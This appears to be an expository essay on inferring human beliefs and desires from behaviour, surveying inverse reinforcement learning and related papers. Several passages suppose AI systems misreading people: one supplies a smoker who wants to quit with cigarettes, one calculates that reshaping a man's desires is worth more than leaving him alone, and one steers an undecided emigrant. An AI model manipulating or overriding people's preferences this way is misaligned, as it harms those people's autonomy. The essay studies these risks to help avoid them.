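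Information is useful to Maya only if it might change what she does, so an observer can learn about her desires from which sources she would pay for. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that A is open, and a neighbour's opinion will either raise this to 70% or lower it to 30%. If u is 1.5, A is worth 1.05 at 70% and only 0.45 at 30%, so the opinion might lead her to choose A instead of B. If u is 4, A is worth at least 1.2 either way, so she would choose A whatever the neighbour said and has no use for the opinion. If she is willing to pay for it, the observer can rule out a u of 4.

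In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, Whitmeyer (2024) proved that if an observer knows what a person believes to begin with, a finite number of the person's rankings of information sources shows which actions the person would ever choose and which beliefs would make each one best. Rankings alone don't determine the scale of the utilities. If the observer also has a few facts about how much more utility one source provides than another, they can work out the whole utility function except for amounts that don't depend on the action, such as Maya's enjoyment of sunshine.

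If the observer doesn't know the original belief, however, rankings of information can't reveal it. Whitmeyer shows that any starting belief that gives every state a positive probability can fit them. He presents this as good news, because an observer can work out what information is worth to someone without knowing what they believe. For inferring beliefs, it is the same problem as before, since rescaling the utilities state by state can offset a different starting belief. If Maya started at 0.3 and her utilities were rescaled in this way, she would value every source exactly as she did originally.

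### Lewis's radical interpretation

In *Radical interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the masses and charges of his particles, his whole physical history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. We don't know what he believes, wants or means by his words, and Lewis asks how the physical facts could determine this.

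He answers with principles that link the physical facts to the mental ones. The rationalisation principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of his behaviour as an attempt to maximise expected utility. The principle of charity requires that he believe and desire roughly what we would, given his life history and evidence. Other principles connect his beliefs to his speech, and so to the meanings of his words.

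The wife maximises expected utility in both accounts, so rationalisation alone can't separate them, but charity can. If her husband's doctors have told her that one patient in ten recovers from a case like his, we would probably put his chance of recovery at 10% in her place, so we should attribute that belief to her. Similarly, if Maya has found A open on eight of her last ten visits, it is more charitable to attribute to her a belief of 0.8 that A is open than one of 0.3. The record of what people perceived is valuable because it is evidence about their beliefs that doesn't depend on what they chose.

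A major objection to charity is that it lets interpreters read their own views into other people. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* asks whether we can understand someone on her own terms or must always fit her behaviour to our own agendas and preconceptions. The wife may be devout and expect a miracle, or she may distrust doctors. In either case, a sceptical interpreter who attributes 10% to her would be describing his own belief.

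Lewis can reply that, under the principle of charity, the interpreter should attribute to her the beliefs he would hold if he had lived her life, including her religious upbringing and any bad experiences with hospitals, rather than the beliefs he holds now. Charity is also only one of several principles, so what she says and does can count against it. Refusing to use it wouldn't make the interpreter neutral, because he would still need some way to choose between 10% and 90%. Savage's assumption that money is worth the same to her in both states is a less plausible guess about her than one based on charity.

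I think this reply works when people differ because they have had different experiences, but it works less well when they respond differently to the same experiences, as when one person hopes for the best and another expects the worst. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically by asking only about Karl and not about others of his kind. Looking at other people helps here too, because an observer who knew how relatives usually respond to a one-in-ten prognosis wouldn't have to rely on what he would believe himself. If most of them are twice as hopeful as the doctors, he should start by assuming that the wife puts the chance at 20%.

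## Allow for people who do not maximise utility

Even a perfect utility maximiser's behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire. Real people are harder to interpret because they make the same mistakes repeatedly, and an observer who assumes they maximise utility will treat those mistakes as evidence of what they want.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose she smokes on 95 of the 100 occasions when she could. With β = 1, an observer would infer that smoking is worth 2.9 more to her than not smoking, and more data like this would make the observer more confident. Any positive β would lead to the conclusion that she prefers smoking, because softmax choice always makes the better of two options more probable. The observer's model would predict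 her smoking very well, but an AI that relied on it would keep supplying her with cigarettes even though she wishes to quit.

Some smokers are happy to smoke, and they may behave just like smokers who want to quit. The observer therefore has to infer both what a smoker desires and how she turns her desires into actions.

### Any desire fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle both questions. They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the person's whole policy and can predict every action in every situation. He then tries to split the policy into two parts:

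planner(reward) = policy

The reward function gives a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. A planner and reward function fit the policy if the planner produces that policy when given the reward function.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. So the smoker may value her health above everything, or care only about stamps, and have a planner that makes her smoke either way.

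Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three especially simple pairs, which they call degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do everything she does, including her slips |
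| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

All three predict her behaviour perfectly, but none describes a woman who wants to quit and gives in to cravings. Watching a maximiser in new environments can reveal more about their desires, but watching her in new environments can't distinguish these pairs, because each pair already predicts what she does in every situation.

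Choosing the wrong pair can do a lot of harm. Suppose an AI must either give the smoker cigarettes or hide them, and each option is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst mistake is to pick an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which leaves her 2 worse off. If the AI knows nothing about her desires, either choice could be that mistake. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy has a lower worst-case expected loss.

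The general version uses regret, which is how much less reward the person gets than the best policy would have given them, measured by their real reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem about corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the AI can't rule out that reward function.

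### Why simplicity doesn't help

It is no surprise that an observer who assumes nothing learns nothing. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs something, and argue in three steps that this prior favours the wrong pairs:

1. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so a program for any fitting pair is almost a program for the policy too. No fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy.
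2. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length.
3. A pair that sensibly separates desires from mistakes contains information that isn't in the policy, so it is longer.

Suppose the smoker's policy takes a million bits to write down. A degenerate pair adds a few lines to it, which take 200 bits, while the sensible pair adds an account of her biases, which takes 5,000. A prior that halves with each bit then favours the degenerate pair by 2^4,800 to 1. More data can't change these odds, because both pairs already predict everything she does.

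The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a description of someone's mistakes depends partly on who is judging. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds when a researcher argued with them.

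A separate result doesn't depend on the third step. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in the sensible pair and have the planner reverse it back before using it, the new pair produces the same policy and is only slightly longer. So if it is plausible that the smoker wants to be healthy and often fails, an almost equally simple explanation is that she wants to ruin her health and often fails, for example when she eats vegetables.

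### Computation time and Freeman's algorithm

Freeman's speed prior penalises slow programs as well as long ones, so it might seem to avoid the problem. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a cost of this form:

cost = length + log(time)

If the logarithms are base 2, this is the speed prior in bits. The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, so it takes no longer to run than the policy alone and is still among the least complex explanations by this measure.

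The greedy planner is slower because it checks the reward for each available action, and each check runs the whole policy. But with eight actions, this adds only three bits to the penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way to avoid the delay. If the planner can read the reward function's program, it can detect that the program only checks for the policy's own action, and run the policy once. So penalising computation time doesn't fix the simplicity prior when the planner is unknown.

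Freeman's algorithm assumes that people maximise utility. This fixes the planner and rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs, but it doesn't rule out a reward for one's own behaviour. If the smoker gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she actually does, and 1 is the highest reward available, then her behaviour is the best policy however far ahead she plans. Freeman's limit on the size of utilities doesn't exclude this reward function, which uses only the values 0 and 1.

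Fixing the planner helps when the person really is a maximiser. The shortest program for that person's policy would probably combine a maximiser with their real utility function. A utility function that just rewarded them for acting as they do would have to contain both, so it would be longer than the real one, which can use the maximiser that the algorithm already supplies. But the smoker isn't a maximiser. If she knows the risks, no utility function that puts her health first can reproduce her behaviour, so the algorithm has to treat smoking as something she desires or attribute to her a false belief that she doesn't hold, such as that cigarettes are harmless.

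Freeman could have assumed that a person's utilities depend only on outcomes, not on their own actions. That assumption would be false of people who dance for the sake of dancing, and the smoker would still appear to want nicotine in her blood, because that is an outcome.

### Objections and normative assumptions

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair has an extremely long one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, so they limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which running a planner, reversing a sign and a few similar operations take little code. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. Still, a language that favoured the sensible pair would already contain the answer, which its designer would have had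 to find some other way.

Other critics suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest would spread the complexity as evenly as required.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest replacing the simplicity prior with one based on resource rationality, the theory that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. Such a prior favours planners that a sensible person with a limited brain might use, which would make an anti-greedy planner very improbable. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it would treat human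 goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection is weaker if the theory describes only how people plan and leaves their goals open. Even then, the theory assumes that people are trying to do well by their own standards, which their behaviour can't prove.

The most obvious objection is that people judge one another's desires and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a desire or a mistake. Lewis's principle of charity is one example. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

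They hope that a few such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data. Some would be uncontroversial. For example, "people don't generally aim for what they hate" excludes the anti-greedy pair and makes it very unlikely that the smoker wants to ruin her health. It is harder to say whether her craving or her wish to quit should count as what she really wants.

Looking inside someone's head might provide evidence that behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, acts confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. These desires are opposites, but they lead to the same action through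 different calculations, so an observer who could see the calculation might be able to tell which desire she had. The observer would first need to know what each part of her brain represents, which is a difficult problem.

Without good assumptions, an AI could have a reason to change what people want. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to a man's present desires being his real ones, and 5% to his real desires being whatever he ends up pursuing after the AI has influenced him. If it leaves him alone, he gets 40 out of 100. If it turns him into someone who pursues an easily satisfied desire, he gets 38 by his present desires and 100 by the new one. The AI calculates that changing him is worth 0.95 × 38 + 0.05 × 100 = 41.1, so it changes him. Armstrong and Mindermann call this overriding a person's reward function, which they define as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour serves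 that function badly.

### Model temptation and false beliefs

A practical way forward is to give the planner specific human weaknesses and infer their strength along with the person's desires. Evans and colleagues model two: false beliefs about the state of the world, and hyperbolic discounting, which makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. (Mistaken ideas about how the world works need a similar treatment.) Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d steps away counts for this fraction of its full value:

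1 / (1 + k · d)

The number k sets how strongly the person discounts delayed rewards. With k = 1 and delays measured in days, the person values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, but values $100 in 30 days at 3.23 and $110 in 31 days at 3.44. So the person at first prefers to wait for the $110, then switches to taking the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

What such a person does depends on whether they see the switch coming. A naive planner assumes that they will still have today's priorities later, while a sophisticated planner knows that they won't. In Evans and colleagues' example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. The shortest route to the café passes one branch of the doughnut shop, and another branch is nearer to where they start. Suppose the café is worth 15, a doughnut is worth 6, and k = 1:

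| Option | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 3 | 6/4 = 1.50 |
| Doughnut shop on the way | 4 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
| Café by the shortest route | 6 | 15/7 = 2.14 |
| Café by a detour | 8 | 15/9 = 1.67 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the shortest route. At the door of the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth the full 6 to her, while the café, two steps further on, is worth only 15/3 = 5, so she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the shortest route would end in a doughnut worth 1.20 to her now, so she takes the detour.

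If Alice had wanted a doughnut from the start, she would have gone to the nearer branch. An observer who looked only at where she ended up would miss this and conclude that she preferred doughnuts. With these distances and k = 1, her path makes sense only if the café is worth between 10.5 and 18, because she would not have set out for it at a lower value and would have resisted the doughnut at a higher one.

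Evans and colleagues' algorithm considers many possible people, who differ in their utilities, beliefs, k, level of softmax noise and type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting). It then uses Bayes' rule to give each a probability. This allows for quite different explanations of the same path. For example, if the noodle shop on Beth's detour is closed, she may have taken the detour to avoid temptation, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was shut.

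They compared the algorithm with human judges in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the walker knew which places were open, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.
- They gave other people no such background and asked them to explain one path in their own words, with 31 people explaining Alice's and 40 explaining Beth's. False beliefs and simple preferences were now more common explanations than temptation, and the algorithm also gave them more weight.
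- They showed 50 people three trips by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The third result is weaker than it looks. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. An even split would still be far from general agreement that people prefer whatever they choose most often.

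The same model could explain the smoker, because a cigarette gives pleasure now and does harm later. If she throws away a full packet at night and buys another in the morning, temptation explains both actions, while a steady desire to smoke explains only the purchase. Evans and colleagues take people's undiscounted utilities as their real preferences, which is a normative assumption. It implies that the smoker really prefers to throw the packet away. Many smokers would agree, but someone who regretted missing every party to study might reject the assumption.

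### Model people who plan only a few steps ahead

People also fail because planning is hard. *Building machines that better understand human goals* (Gordon, 2020) describes an experiment in which an 18-month-old child watches a man carry a stack of books to a closed cabinet and bang them against the door. The child walks over and opens the cabinet. The man's failed plan still showed what he wanted.

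*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that can make this kind of inference. One of the tests is a maze of locked doors in which each key works only once and the player wants one of three gems. In one run, the player uses her only key on the first door between her and the blue gem, without noticing that she will need two more keys to reach it. She can no longer get those keys, so the blue gem is now out of reach. The algorithm has to infer from her actions that she wanted it anyway.

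Their model of the player works like this:

1. She draws a random limit on how many positions she will consider. With the researchers' usual settings, the average is about 38.
2. She searches for a route from where she is. She tends to explore positions that seem to lie on a short route to the goal, but with some randomness.
3. When she reaches the limit, she follows her unfinished plan as far as it goes, and then plans again.

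The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, uses sequential Monte Carlo to sample and reweight candidates, each with a goal and an unfinished plan. It extends a plan only when the player's actions have gone past its end. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, explained that to infer someone's goals, "you don't need to think further ahead than they do."

They compared this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses softmax choice and computes a complete policy for every goal in advance. The table shows how often each method's most probable goal was correct after three-quarters of a run, and the average computing time per step. The last column gives the accuracy of a version of the standard method that used advance knowledge of which situations would come up, which would be impossible in practice.

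| Task | Limited planner | Standard method | Standard method with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: 3 goals | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems: 3 goals | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks: 5 goals | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers: 20 goals | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100% |

The standard method did badly on the larger tasks mainly because it never finished computing its policies. When given advance knowledge, it was slightly more accurate than the limited planner, so these figures are better evidence of the limited planner's speed than of greater accuracy in modelling mistakes.

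A comparison with people is more relevant to mistakes. Eight people judged the player's goal in ten runs, six of which included detours or failures. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited planner's and at 0.51 with the standard method's, even though the standard method was given information in advance. In one run, the player turned back to fetch a second key. People and the limited planner inferred that she wanted the gem behind the second door. The standard method still assigned a higher probability to a different gem, because it assumes softmax choice, which makes undoing a step at random quite probable.

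Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recorded five people doing two of the tasks. The algorithm identified the right goal 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the blocks, although it didn't know how these people planned. It did worst, at 43%, with simulated players who judged their progress on the blocks only by counting the finished parts of the goal, partly because their behaviour was highly random.

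The algorithm needs a list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this requirement by using the player's actions to generate possible goals. For instance, when the player puts the letter "i" on top of "n", "pink" becomes a candidate word.

Limited planning explains people who don't see a problem coming. It doesn't explain the smoker, who sees it perfectly well.

### Learn from several people who all fall short

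Another approach avoids describing people's mistakes and only limits how costly they can be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, collect behaviour from several people and set an upper bound, ε, on how far each one falls short of the best possible result. They keep every reward function r that respects all of the bounds:

best value under r − person k's value under r ≤ εₖ, for every person k

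Suppose three cafés have rewards that add up to 1. Anna always goes to the first, whose reward is at most 0.1 below the best. The third café could then be worth as much as 0.55, with the first at 0.45. If Ben always goes to the second, and its reward is also at most 0.1 below the best, the third can be worth at most 0.4, with the other two at 0.3 each.

In a simulated test, walkers crossed a 20-by-20 grid containing 20 portals. Each walker knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest, so nobody behaved close to optimally. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. This error dropped from 0.389 with one walker to 0.043 with twenty. For a standard method based on softmax choice, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high rewards to whatever people do often. If nineteen of twenty walkers pass a portal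 without using it, the portal isn't worth using under the reward that the standard method infers.

They also trained a small language model on five sources of answers to arithmetic problems, each of which could use only one of five tools correctly. The model learned to score answers, and they tested how often it scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one. Its success rate rose from 63.7% with one source to 75.2% with all five. The standard method averaged 32.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

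The result depends mostly on the bounds, which can exclude the real reward function if they are too strict and exclude very little if they are too loose. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them. A reward function that gives every action the same value satisfies any set of bounds. To avoid choosing it, they pick the reward function that best separates the people's behaviour from a baseline known to be worse, such as acting at random. Both the bounds and the baseline are judgements about how well people are doing, so they are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

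### Learn from someone who is still learning

People may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. The person learns how good each film was, but the observer sees only which films they chose.

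They first assume only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one. Over time, the observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1, when rewards run from 0 to 1. But the observer can't learn how much the person likes anything else. Someone who watches thrillers every night may dislike all other films, or may like every film equally.

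With a stronger assumption, he can learn more. Suppose the person uses softmax choice and their estimates of the rewards gradually become correct. The observer can then infer the rewards from how often they choose each option. For two options, the formula is:

difference in reward = (1/β) · log(share choosing the first / share choosing the second)

Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies to someone with β = 1, who picks at random for 20 evenings before learning this. After 100 evenings, the difference inferred from the expected share of each genre is 0.78, because the early random choices still count. After 1,000 evenings, it is 0.98. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error shrinks in this way as long as the person learns fast enough and keeps trying every option occasionally.

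These results are theoretical, and the second requires the observer to know β. They also assume that experience eventually corrects the person. This is plausible for films but less so for the smoker, who already has plenty of experience of cigarettes.

### Let foresight vary with the situation

The same person may plan further ahead on an empty road than in heavy traffic. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer one reward function together with several planners that share it. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough learned estimate for later rewards. Another network then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

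They tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what people did in held-out episodes.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
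| Copying behaviour without inferring a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying foresight improved predictions, but copying still predicted people best. Nobody knows these people's real rewards, but the new reward functions correlated with the standard ones at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Changing the planner therefore changed the inferred desires only moderately.

The inferred rewards distinguish what people want from what they do. Kim and colleagues divided the road-crossing task into ten kinds of situation, based on where the person was and how close the cars were. In six of them, people stood still more often than they moved forward, yet the inferred reward favoured moving forward in all ten. This makes sense for someone who wants to cross and is waiting for a gap.

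The researchers also tested whether inferred foresight was related to personality. People whose foresight varied less across situations tended to be more anxious (correlation −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after allowing for their task scores. On the motorway, the measured change in foresight near other cars was only weakly consistent when the researchers retrained the model.

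### Whether people have a utility function

These repairs all change the planner but still assume that each person has a single utility or reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They doubt that researchers could ever list every human bias, and argue that even a perfect list wouldn't be enough, because assigning one number to each outcome may misdescribe what people value.

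Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may find that neither option is better but that they aren't equally good either. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the result a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between the two countries would choose whichever one offered an extra £500 a year, but someone with a preferential gap may be as torn as before. They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind.

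A utility function has to rank one country above the other or value them equally. If she stays, an observer will infer that she values staying more. An AI that relies on this inference may steer her towards similar choices before she has made up her mind.

One reply is that a rational person can't have preferential gaps because others could exploit her. Suppose she has a flat with a balcony, and has a gap between living there and living in a cottage. She swaps the flat for the cottage, then swaps the cottage for the same flat without its balcony, because she has a gap there too. She now has a flat she thinks is worse than the one she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. They also point out that many utility functions would take more computation to maximise than anyone could manage.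 An observer who wants to know what people are like can't assume that they meet a standard of rationality just because they should.

Some values also concern a whole course of events. For example, whether it is good to turn up at noon may depend on whether the person promised to. A reward for each moment can express this only if the description of the moment includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories can also express it, but is flexible enough to give 1 to exactly what the person did and 0 to everything else, as the greedy pair's reward function does.

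Preferences also change over time and vary with context. The smoker may have enjoyed smoking at 20 but want to quit at 40, and she may now want a cigarette only when she is with friends. Averaging these preferences would suggest that she mildly wants to smoke, which may never have been true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to satisfy them.

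Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then weigh these standards against each other as far as they can, and finally choose. The weighing may leave some options unranked. Other researchers have developed ways to represent such values, including a separate number for each standard and a range of utilities instead of a single one. If one country's utility ranges from 3 to 8 and another's from 5 to 6, the observer can leave them unranked. But choices alone may not reveal which standards a person used, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply some of the meaning of words like "helpful" and "honest".

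Utility functions can be useful even when they aren't exactly true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" as a basis for economics, and accept that utility functions can represent preferences approximately. Utility functions are also compact. One that covers 1,000 outcomes needs only 1,000 numbers, while a full list of comparisons has 499,500 entries and doesn't help predict how someone would rank a new outcome. Models with utility functions can also transfer well to new choices, as Andrews and colleagues found with one that allowed for people's distorted view of probabilities.

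The approximation works best within a single context, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another. For example, someone choosing a café can weigh the coffee against the walk, and will lose little if an AI gets the balance slightly wrong. But a person deciding whether to emigrate may have no settled trade-off between her values for an AI to infer, and confidently reporting one could do more harm than asking her.

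## Check the inferred beliefs and desires

The algorithms always return an answer, even for someone with no settled values. Anyone judging that answer can run four tests, starting with the one that takes the least work. If the method fails an early test, the later ones are hardly worth running.

| Test | What passing it shows | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recover known beliefs and desires from simulated people | The method works on people who fit its assumptions | Real people don't plan in the way the method assumes |
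| 2. Predict actions left out of the fitting | The model has captured a pattern in the behaviour | A different belief and desire would predict the same actions |
| 3. Predict actions after a change in information or payoffs | The model separates beliefs from desires well enough to predict that change | The same prize is worth more in one state of the world than in another |
| 4. Compare the result with what the person says | The person's account supports the inference | The person and the model are wrong in the same way |

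### Simulated people

The first test uses simulated Mayas whose values of p and u are known. We simulate as many mornings for each as the real record contains, run the inference on their choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. Researchers tested inverse rational control this way. In the café example, the test would show that the record determines only the product p · u.

Simulations also show how much data to collect. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) used them in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* and found that they needed about 100 choices per person to measure what each person cared about.

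It helps to add some simulated people who break the method's assumptions, such as a Maya who goes to Café A out of habit. The method's inferences about her will probably be wrong, but the observer will learn by how much and in which direction.

### Held-out actions

The second test measures how well the model predicts a part of the record that was set aside before fitting. Setting aside whole weeks makes the test harder than setting aside scattered mornings, because a scattered morning usually resembles the mornings just before and after it.

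A model's good predictions are weak evidence that it has inferred a person's beliefs and desires correctly. Rawat and Rust point out that if the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it, the model fits their behaviour perfectly. This reward only restates what the person does, like the degenerate explanations in the previous section.

### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million held-out trips from other dates. The model gives every stretch of road a penalty based on features such as travel time, length and surface, and recommends the route with the lowest total. Nearly all of its 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road.

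They measured route quality by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. The baseline was a formula that used travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, which had data in fewer places, the gain was about 24%.

The model is therefore better at recommending the routes people take, but this doesn't show why they take them. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation, and many were presumably following its suggestions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of this field, similarly notes that the observed routes may not reveal the preferences of the population because a platform selected them.

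Some of the learned preferences are corrections to the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave the gated stretch a large bonus, as if drivers liked it. In the cities used for development, the model matched 46.3% of drives without the adjustments for individual roads and 50.3% with them. Some of that gain may reflect real tastes, such as a liking for a scenic road, but the held-out trips can't show how much. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect people's true preferences.

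Like other standard inverse reinforcement learning models, this one assumes that people's beliefs are correct. It uses travel times estimated from past traffic, so if a driver avoids a bridge because she wrongly expects a queue, the model can only represent her choice as a dislike of the bridge.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* assesses the results of other researchers who have extended this approach. One model of taxi routes in Shanghai predicted trips to destinations missing from its training data. The review warns that this doesn't prove the same rewards would apply in another city or under different policies. Another study used surveys and smart-card data from two cities to predict how many people would travel at different times, but matching these totals doesn't identify any individual's preferences. Barnes and colleagues suggested personalising their model, and *A Decision-Focused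 Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) addresses personalised routes.

### Change information and payoffs separately

Suppose Maya goes to A on 65% of mornings. With β = 3, this means going to A is worth 1.2 to her. She may be confident that A is open and like it mildly (p = 0.8, u = 1.5), or doubt that it is open and like it a lot (p = 0.3, u = 4).

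New information about whether A is open changes what she believes without changing what she wants, so any change in her behaviour must come from her belief. If a model has the wrong starting belief for her, its prediction of how much the news affects her will be wrong. A free pastry at Café B gives her a new reason to go there but no information about whether A is open, so her response shows how much she wants the pastry.

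A short experiment could go like this:

1. Fit the model to Maya's earlier choices and write down its predictions for every condition.
2. Each morning, toss one coin to decide whether to send her a message saying if A is open, and another to decide whether B will offer her a pastry. Tell her about any pastry before she sets out.
3. Explain the coin tosses to her in advance, so that she doesn't take the lack of a message as a hint that A is closed.
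4. Compare how often she goes to A in each condition with the predictions.

If the pastry is worth 0.5 to her, the two explanations predict that she will go to A this often:

| Condition | Confident, likes A mildly | Doubtful, likes A a lot |
|---|---|---|
| No message, no pastry | 65% | 65% |
| Message that A is open | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Pastry at B | 29% | 29% |
| Message that A is open, and pastry at B | 50% | Almost 100% |

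The message distinguishes the two explanations, especially when B also offers a pastry. Under the confident explanation, there is only a 3% chance that she would go to A on five such mornings in a row. Her ordinary choices already determine p · u, so learning that u is 4 also shows that p was 0.3.

Her choices on mornings with a pastry and no message can't distinguish these explanations, but we can use them to check the model's estimate of how much she values the pastry. If she went to A on half of those mornings, instead of 29%, the pastry would be worth only 0.2 to her.

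Each change has to affect only her beliefs or only her desires. A voucher for A would be a poor test of desire because its value to her depends on whether she believes A is open. A message from a friend sitting in A would be a poor test of belief, since she might go there to see the friend.

Even a careful experiment can fail to detect state-dependent utility. As in the earlier example of rescaled utilities, a model can be wrong about a utility maximiser's beliefs and still predict how they respond to news.

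Rawat and Rust cite two larger field experiments, from 2006 and 2026, in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment would change people's behaviour. This is stronger evidence for the model than predicting more choices made under the old conditions. However, if a treatment changes both information and payoffs, a correct prediction doesn't show that the model is right about each.

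### Ask the person

Morris and colleagues compared inferred preferences with stated ones. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each with nine listed attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. The researchers inferred from these choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, then asked participants what weights they thought they had used.

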